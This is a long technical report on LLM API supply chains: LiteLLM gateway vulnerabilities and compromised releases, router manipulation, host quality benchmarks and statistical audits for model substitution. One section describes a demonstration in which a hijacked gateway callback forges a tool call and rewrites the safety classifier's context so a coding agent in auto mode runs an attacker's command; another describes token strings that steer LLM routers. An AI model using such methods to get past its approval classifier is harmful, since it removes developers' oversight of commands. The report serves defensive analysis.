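| The same flaw through the connection test | A gateway with no administrator key, or with the example key from the documentation | Keys stored in the gateway's environment, including the administrator key | Version 1.83.14 blocks it in Zenity's tests |
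| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Control of the gateway's configuration and administrator login | Version 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-47101 and CVE-2026-47102 | An ordinary user account | Administrator access | Version 1.83.14-stable |
| CVE-2026-59823 | An account with few privileges | Redirected requests and the provider keys inside them | Patch available by October 2026 |

An operator who installed version 1.83.14-stable in April was safe from most of these. But updating does not undo changes an attacker has already made, so Obsidian Security advises operators to check who holds the administrator role and to replace the keys stored on the gateway if they suspect a leak.

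### From control of the gateway to control of the agent

Obsidian Security then showed what an attacker can do to an agent from a compromised gateway. Its researchers connected Claude Code to a LiteLLM gateway and turned on auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the developer, approves commands. They then took over the gateway and installed a callback, which is code that LiteLLM runs on each request and response. Operators normally use callbacks for jobs such as logging.

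In the demonstration, the developer opens Claude Code and types "hello". LiteLLM forwards the message to the model provider and receives a genuine answer. The callback replaces the answer with a tool call the attacker wrote. Claude Code sends the command to the classifier for a safety check, but that request also passes through the gateway, where the callback rewrites the context so the command appears to be allowed. Claude Code then runs the command, which gives the attacker remote control of the developer's machine. The callback removes the forged tool call from the next request, so the provider never receives it.

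This demonstrates a problem with auto mode that had been only theoretical. Nobody had to trick the model, and in this case the right model answered, so a test of the model's identity would probably have found nothing wrong.

The demonstration needed full control of the gateway, and LiteLLM has fixed the flaws that Obsidian Security's researchers used to get it. But in current releases an administrator can still make the gateway's server run programs, which Obsidian describes as a trade-off rather than a bug. Callbacks loaded from the configuration file don't appear in LiteLLM's administration pages, so an operator looking for one has to inspect the file and check that nobody has altered the installed code.

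### Two attacks on LiteLLM's release process

In two other cases, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM before operators installed it. Most people who install LiteLLM as a Python package get it from PyPI, a public index of Python software. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 there, which contained code for stealing passwords and keys. The code sent what it found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its releases.

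Estimates of how long the packages were available differ. LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaff, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes and that they were gone by 16:00 UTC. An NHS Digital security alert puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the upload. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems, and this longer window is the sensible one to use.

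The March attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway and its components, because the image used fixed versions of those components. Some people installed a bad version without choosing LiteLLM themselves, because another program they used depended on it and accepted the newest version. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in Google's Mandiant security team and rebuilt its release process before publishing version 1.83.0.

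A second attack in October got past the new release process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published an administrator key for an internal tool that runs coding agents. Staff removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, where the company keeps its code. The token let the attacker control all of the company's repositories. The attacker then collected more credentials, including tokens from two engineers, and looked mainly for keys to inference providers.

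To publish the malicious version, the attacker pointed LiteLLM's release tool at a different repository. A release normally needs approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule that week to speed up releases. Any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it, so the attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Users who requested `litellm` received software from a source that LiteLLM had not chosen, much as a program's request for a familiar model name can go to a server run by an unknown party.

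Version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and LiteLLM had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23. Using the official Docker image gave no protection this time, and LiteLLM removed the images by 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of affected organisations is probably far lower, since automated systems often download the same package many times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach.

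In both cases, the malicious code was designed to steal credentials. Neither LiteLLM nor Martin describes it changing model routes, but it could have led to such changes. In March, part of the code was in the file that runs the gateway's server, which handles every request. The code also searched environment variables, where operators commonly keep the gateway's administrator key. If an operator removed the bad package but kept the old administrator key, the attacker could still have changed routes weeks later. This is why LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the machine as well as reinstall the software.

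### Routers that choose a model from the prompt

Some routers estimate a prompt's difficulty from its text, then send easy prompts to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Anyone who can add text to the prompt may be able to influence which model receives it, without access to any settings.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues tested this in *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) by searching for short token strings that would raise a router's estimate of a question's difficulty. The search starts with an arbitrary string, tries replacing individual tokens and keeps the replacements that increase the router's score. The resulting string does not depend on the question, so an attacker can prepare it once and add it to any prompt.

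The strings caused routers to choose the expensive model, whether the researchers could inspect the router or had to prepare the string on a different one. The strings also worked on commercial routers, and they did not make the answers worse. The researchers could produce strings natural enough to pass one obvious defence, a filter that rejects prompts containing improbable sequences of words.

Sending a prompt to a better model mainly costs the operator money. Sending it to a weaker model matters more for safety, because that model might handle a sensitive task badly or be easier to manipulate. The same kind of search could in principle look for text that lowers the difficulty score. An agent's prompt often includes web pages and files written by strangers, so an attacker might be able to plant this text without an account. But the main results concern upgrades and are only indirect evidence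 that downgrades would work as well. An operator can remove the risk by choosing the model in advance for sensitive tasks, but then loses the savings the router was meant to provide on them.

### How often attackers change routes

Some of the few figures on what attackers try come from Zenity Labs, which ran honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) that looked like LiteLLM gateways. Between 7 April and 1 June 2026, the honeypots received 2,721 requests meant to set an upstream address. Of these, 2,704 used the connection test to steal keys, and 16 used an ordinary model request, mostly to try to get credentials from the cloud company hosting the gateway. Only one was meant to save a changed address in the gateway's model list, where it would have affected later requests.

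Even that one was probably not a serious attempt to capture traffic. Zenity calls the address attacker-controlled but lists it as 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself. Requests for that model would have gone back to the gateway's own machine and most likely failed. It may have been a test of whether the gateway would save the entry.

All 2,704 connection-test requests had the same browser signature, and most of the addresses they came from sent exactly 159 each. Zenity attributes them to one automated tool. The figures therefore describe the choices of perhaps three or four attackers, one of whom sent nearly all the requests. They don't show that more than 99% of attackers want keys rather than to change routes.

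Decoys are also bad at attracting this attack because they have no real users, so there are no conversations to read or agents to hijack. In Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*, nearly all the traffic aimed at administrator functions came with a default key or no key. Zenity saw no one using a low-privilege account, although Check Point and Obsidian Security had both found ways to exploit one. Decoys have no employees with ordinary accounts, which may explain why Zenity saw no such attacks. A dishonest employee would attack the company's real gateway, where Zenity has no sensors.

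The evidence is firmer that attackers break into LiteLLM gateways for other purposes. Wiz saw attackers exploit a flaw in how LiteLLM checks access to external tools, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw gives attackers access to the databases and other services connected to a gateway, but Wiz does not report anyone using it to change where model requests go.

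The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that route changes are rare, because a careful attacker would leave few signs. Running prompts on a stolen key creates charges that the owner may notice, but an attacker who redirects a model's traffic and forwards it to the real provider adds no charges, and users still get good answers. To detect the redirection, an operator would have to compare the upstream addresses in the running gateway with a trusted copy, or look for connections to unfamiliar servers. Zenity recommends blocking outgoing connections to any host the operator has not approved, which would stop a redirected request even if the attacker had already changed the address.

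## Benchmarks of one model across different hosts

An agent can get worse answers than its developer expects even when it gets the model it requested. Hosts of open-weight models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi can start from identical files yet provide services of different quality, and several organisations now publish tests that compare these hosts.

### Why the same weights behave differently

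A published model is mostly a large set of numbers. To serve it, a host also needs an inference engine (software such as vLLM or SGLang that does the calculations), a *chat template* that turns the conversation into one text in the format used in training, settings for choosing each next token, and a *parser* that converts tool calls in the model's output into structured data. A fault in any of these can look like a fault in the model.

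vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such case. An engineer ran Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM and sent it 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own service had returned almost 1,300 valid tool calls on this test, but the vLLM copy returned 218. The engineer found three faults:

1. vLLM omitted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
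2. vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template then printed the list's code into the prompt.
3. The parser accepted tool-call identifiers in only one format. When an older message contained a different format, the model sometimes imitated it, and the parser threw away a usable call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000. Roughly 300 others were still invalid, partly because the model called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating the name of an unavailable tool. A host that ran the weights perfectly but lacked such software would therefore still have scored lower than Moonshot's service.

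Length limits can also lower scores. The research group Epoch AI tested several open models through different hosts and reported in *Why benchmarking is hard* that some hosts cut answers off below their advertised limit. Other hosts had limits too low for the test, since gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer some science questions properly.

Moonshot also investigated complaints about Kimi's benchmark scores and attributed a large share of the complaints to wrong values for temperature and top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they write before answering, and some hosts accept the setting but ignore it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an early example, in which gpt-oss-120b scored poorly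 on Microsoft's Azure because an old version of vLLM ignored the requested effort.

The evidence that quantisation explains the differences between hosts is weaker, although developers often blame it. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, compared hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash by their declared precision and found that the 4-bit hosts scored in the middle of the 8-bit group. If one very low science score is excluded from each group, the 8-bit hosts lead by an average of about one point on each of two tests. This is the expected direction, but the difference is small enough to be chance. OpenRouter has found no measurable effect of quantisation alone on tool calls and more often blames parsers. Moonshot, however, tests hosts on long mathematics answers because it believes short tests can hide the damage.

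Moustafa runs Olly, an AI iMessage assistant, and sends much of its traffic to open models through OpenRouter. He tested every host of two vision models with three tiny images. DeepInfra's endpoint for Qwen3.5 122B read the letter K as R and described solid red as blue, while four other hosts got both right. Two hosts of MiniMax M3 replied that there was no image but returned a success code, which doesn't trigger a fallback.

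### Scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash

OpenRouter runs two tests on each host of its main models. For each run, it sends the questions to one named endpoint with no fallback, so the score reflects only that host.

*GPQA Diamond* has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. OpenRouter normally runs the set ten times. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* explains that the test is meant to find broken endpoints, because if a model usually passes these questions and one host suddenly does badly, the host is the likely cause.

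*TAU-Bench Airline* tests tool use. The model plays an airline support agent with a policy manual and tools for searching flights, changing bookings and paying refunds. Another language model plays the customer. According to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, an agent passes a task only if the final booking database matches the reference solution and the agent has told the customer every required fact. There is no partial credit, so in one example an agent correctly downgraded five reservations but failed because it gave the customer the wrong total saving. But an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing, because the right response is to refuse a cancellation and the test checks only that the database hasn't changed.

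Moustafa recorded the scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 7 September 2026. DeepSeek's own service scored 90.2% on GPQA Diamond and 81.3% on TAU-Bench Airline. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, scored 75.3% and 58.4%. Moustafa says most hosts score 5 to 7 points below DeepSeek on tool calling, but his chart shows 15 of the 31 other hosts strictly within that range and 23 between 4 and 8 points behind.

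His figures for a second model, GLM 5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai, make the pattern less simple.

| Host | DeepSeek V4 Flash: GPQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash: TAU | GLM 5.3 Flash: GPQA | GLM 5.3 Flash: TAU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's developer | 90.2% | 81.3% | 87.0% | 73.2% |
| NovitaAI | 89.3% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepInfra | 89.2% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Wafer | 84.1% | 76.0% | 90.2% | 80.0% |
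| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% | 89.6% | 73.3% |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% | 50.7% | no score |

DigitalOcean had one of the worst science scores for DeepSeek's model but the second-best for Z.ai's, so a host's results with one model are a poor guide to its results with another. The developer's own service isn't always the best either, as Z.ai scored below 15 of the 16 other hosts of its model on tool calling. Using more than one test also helps, because a host can do worse on one than on another. With DeepSeek's model, Sail Research was near the bottom on science questions and about average on tool calls.

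OpenRouter's published standard deviations on TAU-Bench are mostly between one and four points from run to run, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring hosts mean little. DigitalOcean's 23-point gap is too large to be noise. The typical gap of 5 to 7 points is harder to judge, because every host's gap is measured against the same figure, DeepSeek's 81.3%. If that figure was high by chance and DeepSeek's true score is 78%, the typical gap shrinks to 2 to 4 points. The newest leaderboard, last run on 20 November, has GPT-5.1 first with 80.0%, which may hint that 81.3% was high, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the leaderboard ranks most models by their score under default routing.

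DeepSeek's science score, 90.2% on GPQA Diamond, looks better supported. In early December, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page for the model listed results of 90.8% and 89.9% from two outside testers.

The September scores are also averages over 32 days, starting about a week after the model's release on 31 July, so some of the low scores may reflect faults that the host had already fixed. In *Provider Variance* (2025), Clark of OpenRouter reports that hosts of gpt-oss-120b differed widely six days after that model's release but much less a month later. Epoch AI also found that hosts were noticeably worse at serving newer models.

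### Moonshot's vendor verifier

After complaints about Kimi K2's tool calls, Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares other hosts' results with those of Moonshot's own service.

The first measure is whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot does. *Precision* is the share of the host's tool calls made on requests where Moonshot also called one, and *recall* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host matched. The score combines them as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls whose arguments fit the definition the developer supplied.

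Repeated runs of Moonshot's official service don't agree perfectly, because the model's output is partly random. Their F1 averaged 84% for K2 0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. Moonshot set the pass marks slightly below the lowest official run, at 80% and 73%. NovitaAI failed on K2 Thinking with 72.2%, which is too close to the pass mark to mean much.

The most recent table of vendors dates from 15 November 2025. These are some of its results for K2 0905.

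| Host or engine | Requests with a tool call | Trigger F1 | Schema accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Nebius made 644 tool calls, about half of Moonshot's 1,274. If all of them had matched Moonshot calls, its F1 would have been 2 × 644 / (644 + 1,274), or about 67%. It scored 50.6%, so it also called tools on some requests where Moonshot did not. On K2 Thinking, Chutes called tools nearly twice as often as Moonshot, on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests against 1,958.

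Together and three other hosts had schema accuracies of 72 to 73%, close to what vLLM and SGLang scored when Moonshot tested the engines directly. These hosts were most likely running an engine without an extra check like the Enforcer. This fits Moonshot's advice to hosts, which is to install newer engine versions and constrain the output to the schema. These results are more than a year old, and the hosts may well have followed the advice since then.

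In April 2026 Moonshot replaced this test with a broader one, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks, which cover settings, images, long mathematics answers, tool calls and coding. A host has to pass the settings check before the others run. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that this check sends deliberately wrong values for settings such as temperature, and a host passes by rejecting them. A full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is a lot for a customer to repeat every week. Moonshot has promised a public leaderboard and now gives hosts early access to models so that they can find faults before release.

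A test that uses the developer's service as its standard can't separate the effects of the weights from those of extras such as the Enforcer. For its Endpoint Accuracy Index, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) instead runs the official weights on its own machines and scores each host against that copy, with 100% meaning a match.

### Routing by measured quality

OpenRouter uses its test results to decide where to send requests. In October 2025 it offered a hand-picked group of hosts for tool calls on a few models. In March 2026 it automated the choice with Auto Exacto, which cut tool-call errors on the GLM models. Auto Exacto runs by default on requests that include tools and uses the two benchmark scores, speed and the share of malformed tool calls to choose hosts. DeepSeek V3.2's TAU-Bench score rose from 69% to 74% after the change.

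For each model and benchmark, OpenRouter sets a threshold two standard deviations below the median host score from roughly the first 21 days of testing. A host whose current score falls below this threshold goes to the back of the queue. It can still receive requests if the hosts ahead of it fail, or if the developer sorts by price, which turns Auto Exacto off.

Three details limit what the system can catch:

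- OpenRouter says that hosts differ most just after a model's release, which is also when it sets the baseline. An early median that includes many faulty hosts could leave the threshold too low for the rest of the model's life.
- The benchmark scores are 32-day averages. If a host's true score falls from 75% to 55% overnight and OpenRouter tests it evenly, the average is still above 70% a week later. Speed and malformed calls would reveal some faults sooner.
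- Sometimes a parser misses a tool call completely and the agent receives it as ordinary text. OpenRouter records some of these cases but doesn't count them in the error rate. Moustafa met this fault so often that he wrote his own parser to catch it.

Auto Exacto can also move a conversation to another host partway through, even when the first host still has the earlier text cached. In a long agent run, this can improve tool calls, but it also sends the conversation to a second company.

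### When the developer's own service misroutes requests

Requests are still routed when customers buy directly from a model's developer, without intermediaries. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a case in which users' requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong machines, although those machines were running the model they had requested.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing began sending some shorter requests to servers it was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens, and the answers were worse. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

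About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there, and some users were affected much more than the averages suggest. The share was far smaller on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters showed up in answers to English questions. The other, a fault in a compiler for Google's chips, could make the model drop the most likely next token. Whether this happened depended on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

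Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. It corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platforms and Vertex AI on 16 September. The Bedrock rollout was still in progress when Anthropic published the postmortem. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Three bugs with different symptoms on different platforms also produced contradictory complaints, and at first nobody connected the rise in reports on 29 August with that day's load balancing change.

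A simple calculation suggests why an ordinary benchmark would have been unlikely to detect the misrouting. Suppose a correctly configured server answers 90% of questions correctly and a wrong one answers 70%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 points, which is about a third of one question on a 198-question test. Even at 16%, a level that lasted for an hour, the score falls by only 3.2 points. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Pinning the model and provider would not have helped customers, because both were already correct.

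### What a low score says about cause and intent

An agent that used DigitalOcean's endpoint in August would probably have failed more often than one that used DeepSeek's. The score doesn't explain why. Moustafa also tested the reasoning effort setting by sending one prompt to each host at three levels, and DigitalOcean was one of four hosts where the setting seemed to make little difference. Always using low effort could explain DigitalOcean's poor scores, but GMICloud was also one of the four and scored 89.0% on GPQA Diamond.

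Where the cause is known, as with Azure's old engine version, Kimi's template and Anthropic's routing, people who could examine the serving software found it. Benchmark scores were, at best, a sign that something was wrong. A low score also can't show that a different model answered, because showing that requires statistical tests designed for the purpose.

Intent is even harder to establish, because a test score would be the same whether or not the host knew it had reduced the model's quality. Clark writes that OpenRouter doesn't believe any of its providers has ever done so deliberately. OpenRouter knows these companies well and sees their traffic, but they are also its business partners. Artificial Analysis says that providers trade accuracy for speed and lower cost, and sometimes ship bugs. These two views are compatible if a host chooses a cheaper way to run the model and doesn't notice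 or check how it affects the answers.

Customers use interchangeable hosts because they want low prices, spare capacity and failover, and some variation comes with that. The scores are public, and developers can exclude hosts they dislike. This is a convincing reply to complaints about the variation if a developer uses a well-tested model, checks the scores and keeps a short list of good hosts. Moustafa recommends much the same, and adds that developers should check again whenever the model changes.

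It is less convincing for a developer who accepts the defaults and doesn't know that hosts differ. Choosing a host also can't prevent a fault that appears inside that host later, as Anthropic's customers found. The public scores mostly measure competence. OpenRouter's two tests and Moonshot's six checks don't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a team that relies on refusals would have to run its own safety tests on every host on its list.

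## Statistical tests of whether an API serves the model it names

Statistical audits use more of the evidence than a benchmark score does. They compare the returned text, or some feature of it, with what the named model would produce, and calculate how often chance alone would give a difference that large.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

An auditor sends prompts to an API and receives responses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model has a probability distribution over possible responses y to each prompt x. Let P_spec(y|x) be the distribution of the model the provider names, and P_actual(y|x) the distribution that the API's responses come from. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) states the *null hypothesis*, the claim under test, as P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all the auditor's prompts. The alternative is that the two distributions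 differ for some prompts.

Under partial substitution, a provider sends a share ρ of requests to a substitute with distribution R. The API's responses then follow the mixture P_actual = (1 − ρ) × P_spec + ρ × R. With ρ = 0.1, nine in ten responses are genuine, but the auditor doesn't know which ones.

The *false alarm rate* of an audit is the probability that it flags an honest provider. *Power* is the probability that it flags a dishonest one, and it depends on the substitute model, the share of requests sent to that model and the size of the audit. Both numbers matter, because an audit that never flags anyone has a false alarm rate of zero but no power. Auditors usually fix the false alarm rate first, often at 5%, and then look for the test with the most power. At that rate, someone who audits 40 honest endpoints should expect to flag two of them.

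The null hypothesis above is also too strict for practical use. A provider may run the right weights at temperature 0.7 when the auditor assumed 1.0, and with enough requests any good test will detect the difference. A hidden system prompt, a penalty on repeated words or ordinary variation between hosts also produces detectable differences. The auditor wants to know whether the named model could have produced these responses under *some* legitimate configuration, which is a composite null hypothesis. Testing it reduces the test's power, because the audit has to pass every legitimate configuration, however unusual. Someone also has to decide which configurations are legitimate. Serving a model with 4-bit weights could be an ordinary way to save money or a substitution, depending on what the customer thinks they bought.

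### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit as a *two-sample test*, a test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

1. The auditor picks about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten responses to each from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. The main prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
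2. The auditor compares responses to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token (or the same character, if the API returns only text). This count is the Hamming kernel.
3. The test statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is the average similarity within the API's responses, plus the average within the reference responses, minus twice the average between the two groups.
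4. To learn how large the statistic gets by chance, the auditor can shuffle the responses between the groups many times and recalculate it.

Suppose that, on average, two API responses agree at 12 positions, two reference responses also agree at 12, and an API response and a reference response agree at 11. The statistic before scaling is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2. It should be close to zero if both samples come from the same model.

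In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of a model. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but its power was only about 75% for some swaps within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They used a composite null hypothesis, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

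The 11 endpoints may have failed for reasons other than running a different model. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its responses also looked less varied than the reference, as they would at a lower temperature. Gao and colleagues requested temperature 1 but couldn't check whether the host used it. Their null hypothesis allowed for two numerical precisions but not for different sampling settings.

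A pass is also ambiguous. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two providers that had disclosed changes that could affect the output (in its case, quantisation). The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

### Where text-only tests fail

Cai and colleagues studied how well such methods work against a provider that is trying to avoid detection. They considered four strategies the provider could use: serve a quantised copy, substitute another model on a random fraction of requests, use the real model only for benchmark questions it recognises, or withhold information that would help an auditor. They then tested most of the methods an auditor might use.

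| Method | What Cai and colleagues did | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | Trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy | About 50% accuracy, the same as guessing |
| Asking the model | Asked each model 500 times who it was | Family and developer at best; under 5% success on size or precision |
| Model equality testing | Mixed responses from an 8-bit copy with the original's | With 20% from the copy, power of about 5%, no better than chance |
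| Benchmarks | Compared originals with 8-bit copies on four tests | Mostly small differences, sometimes in the copy's favour |
| Exact matching | Turned off random sampling and compared APIs with a local copy on 100 prompts | The outputs never matched exactly |
| Log probabilities | Compared the probabilities a model gives its tokens across software and hardware | The strongest signal, but not perfectly stable |

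The classifier result is informative because the same technique had worked well on easier problems. Earlier work reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and around 80% in telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series. A model's text apparently reveals a lot about its family, less about its size and almost nothing about its numerical precision.

Model equality testing did much worse here than in Gao and colleagues' simulations. On smaller models its power stayed below 20% even when every response came from the quantised copy. The two papers used similar prompts and response lengths, so it isn't obvious why their results differ, and the 77.4% figure probably shouldn't be taken as typical.

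A provider can also hide the temperature it uses, so an auditor who measures a low benchmark score can't tell whether the provider swapped the model or sampled it at a high temperature. On the science test GPQA Diamond, the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored higher than the original (33.2% against 29.6%).

Tests that use log probabilities work only if the provider returns them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. The auditor also needs the model's weights for comparison, so these tests can't be used on proprietary models.

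Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider, and they looked to hardware proof instead. Their evidence is strongest on quantisation. Even their experiment on random substitution mixed in an 8-bit copy of the same model, which is about the hardest substitute to notice, so it provides little evidence about a provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model of another kind.

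### How many requests it takes to detect partial substitution

Suppose an auditor scores each response, and the scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the named model answers. If the provider sends 10% of requests to a substitute model whose responses average 1, the overall average rises by only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The average of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate flags the endpoint when this average exceeds 1.645/√n. For 80% power, the true average must be 0.842/√n above that threshold. If the true average is 0.1, then 0.1 = (1.645 + 0.842)/√n, which gives n = (2.487/0.1)², or about 620 requests.

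If the provider used the substitute on every request, seven requests would be enough. If it used the substitute on 5% of requests, the test would need about 2,500, and at 1% about 62,000, because halving the share quadruples the number needed.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that an auditor can sometimes use fewer requests by counting unusual responses instead of averaging scores. The number needed then grows in proportion to 1/ρ instead of 1/ρ², where ρ is the fraction of requests that the substitute answers. Let q be the fraction of the substitute's responses that the right model would almost never write. To have a probability of at most δ of missing the substitution, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ)/(ρ × q) requests. If q is one half, 80% power (δ = 0.2) takes about 33 requests at 10% substitution and about 320 at 1%.

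This only works if the named model hardly ever writes such responses itself. To keep false alarms at 5% over 33 requests, it must write them no more than about once in 660 responses. The substitute also has to be far from the named model on at least some responses. If it is always just one standard deviation away, as in the first example, and scores follow a normal curve, it would exceed a score of 3 only about 2% of the time. Counting those responses would take well over 2,000 requests, so the average would be the better test.

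### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) builds an audit on this idea. It starts from the observation that legitimate changes to settings such as temperature shift a whole batch of responses together, whereas using another model for some requests adds individual odd responses. The method removes the shared shift and counts the odd responses that remain. It needs only text from the API, but the auditor must also have the named model's weights.

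**Scoring a response.** The auditor feeds the returned text through a local copy of the named model. At each position, the *surprisal* s is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually appeared, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The model's probabilities also determine the surprisal to expect at that position, H (the entropy), and its variance, σ². The score of the response is

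z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

with both sums running over all its tokens. This is the *standardised excess surprisal*. If the model's own text would have a total surprisal of about 20 at these positions, give or take 5, and the actual total is 38, then z = 18/5 = 3.6.

**Aligning the temperature.** All these quantities depend on the temperature T, and the auditor doesn't know the provider's value. API-TAIL tries 151 values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the batch's z scores add up to nearly zero. The more common maximum-likelihood fit gives almost the same temperature, but it weights the responses differently and leaves larger scores under settings that don't behave like a temperature change, such as a repetition penalty.

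**Counting the tail.** The auditor counts the responses with z above 3 and calls the total K.

To set the threshold, the auditor runs the named model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with various temperatures, sampling cut-offs, penalties and precisions, and a default system prompt. For each configuration, the auditor simulates thousands of honest audits and finds the 95th percentile of K. The largest of these percentiles becomes the threshold, and an endpoint fails if its K is higher.

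For audits of 200 requests, the thresholds were between 5 and 8. If z followed a normal distribution, an honest batch of 200 would average only about 0.3 responses with z above 3. Under at least some settings, honest text evidently produces extreme scores far more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the threshold has to come from simulation.

Alignment discards some evidence because it forces the average score to zero, and the 620-request test measures that average. When a substitute wrote 10% of the short Qwen responses, the fitted temperature rose from 0.50 to 0.57, and the higher temperature hid part of the substitution's effect. But skipping alignment was worse, because the threshold then had to cover every legitimate temperature at once, and power fell to zero in three of the four test conditions.

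Mei and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, through OpenRouter. They used one set of responses of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature and another of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. To simulate dishonest providers, they mixed real API responses from other models with locally generated text from the correct model. The figures below give the tests' statistical power for 200 requests with 10% substitution.

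| Named model | Substitute | Short responses | Long responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
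| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

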